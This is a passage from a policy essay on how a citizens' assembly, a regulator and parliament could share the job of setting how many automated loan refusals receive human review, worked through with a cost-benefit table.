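| Trigger | Parliament sets the result that reopens the rule | The assembly says how much failure is tolerable; the regulator designs and runs the measurement |

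Setting the level needs the closest cooperation. In the earlier example, reviewers who read all 1,000 refusals overturned thirty wrong ones but also approved twenty bad loans. If lenders picked files for review at random, reading half would produce half of each result at half the cost. A rule that did more good than harm at 500 files would then do twice as much net good at 1,000, so on this reckoning lenders would have no reason to stop halfway. Experts can improve on random selection by finding the files most likely to contain mistakes.

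| Files reviewed, likeliest mistakes first | Applicants rescued | Bad loans approved |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18 | 6 |
| 500 | 26 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 |

Reviewing 500 files instead of 200 saves eight more applicants from wrongful refusal but adds seven bad loans and 300 reviews. If a wrongful refusal and a bad loan are equally bad, the extra work is worthwhile only when a wrongful refusal is more than 300 times as bad as the burden of one review. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a bad loan, the threshold drops to about 67 times. Reviewing the last 500 files saves only four more applicants and adds seven bad loans, so if the two harms are equal, it makes things worse even if the reviews are no burden.

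The regulator would produce the table and the assembly would weigh the harms, with safeguards to stop sponsors from choosing the assembly's witnesses. Assembly members could also propose a number between the rows, such as 500.

Choosing which files to read first raises Christiano's difficulty again, even though it looks like a technical task. A method that finds the most mistakes overall might rarely pick applicants with unusual credit histories, because the lender has little data on them. The assembly could ask for fifty of the 500 reviews to be chosen at random, so that every applicant had some chance of being reviewed, or it could let any applicant request a review. The regulator would then recalculate the table, and the assembly would vote again.

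Parliament may still prefer 200 files. As with the carbon budgets, it could depart from the advice if it published its reasons, including an estimate of the eight applicants per 1,000 refusals who would no longer be rescued. The law must also specify what happens if parliament never votes. If the old rule stays in force, lenders who like it can keep it by delaying the vote. If the assembly's number takes effect after six months, delay no longer helps them, but a hundred unelected people may set a binding level. Letting parliament replace that number by an ordinary vote at any time would limit the assembly's power.

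The assembly and the regulator could disagree too. If members doubt that reviewers would rescue eighteen people from the first 200 files, a second team can repeat the test and the regulator can publish both results, but voting on the figure would be a mistake. If the regulator says that reading 500 files is "unreasonable", however, it has made a judgement about cost, which the assembly need not accept.

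Some disputes will be about whether a question is technical. The blog post *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several citizens' juries on different parts of AI policy, and another to resolve conflicts between them. For a national rule on loans, a parliamentary committee could settle these disputes more simply, since parliament has the final vote anyway. It would have to hear both bodies in public. If it treated every disputed question as technical and sent it back to the regulator, the regulator would gradually come to choose the level too.
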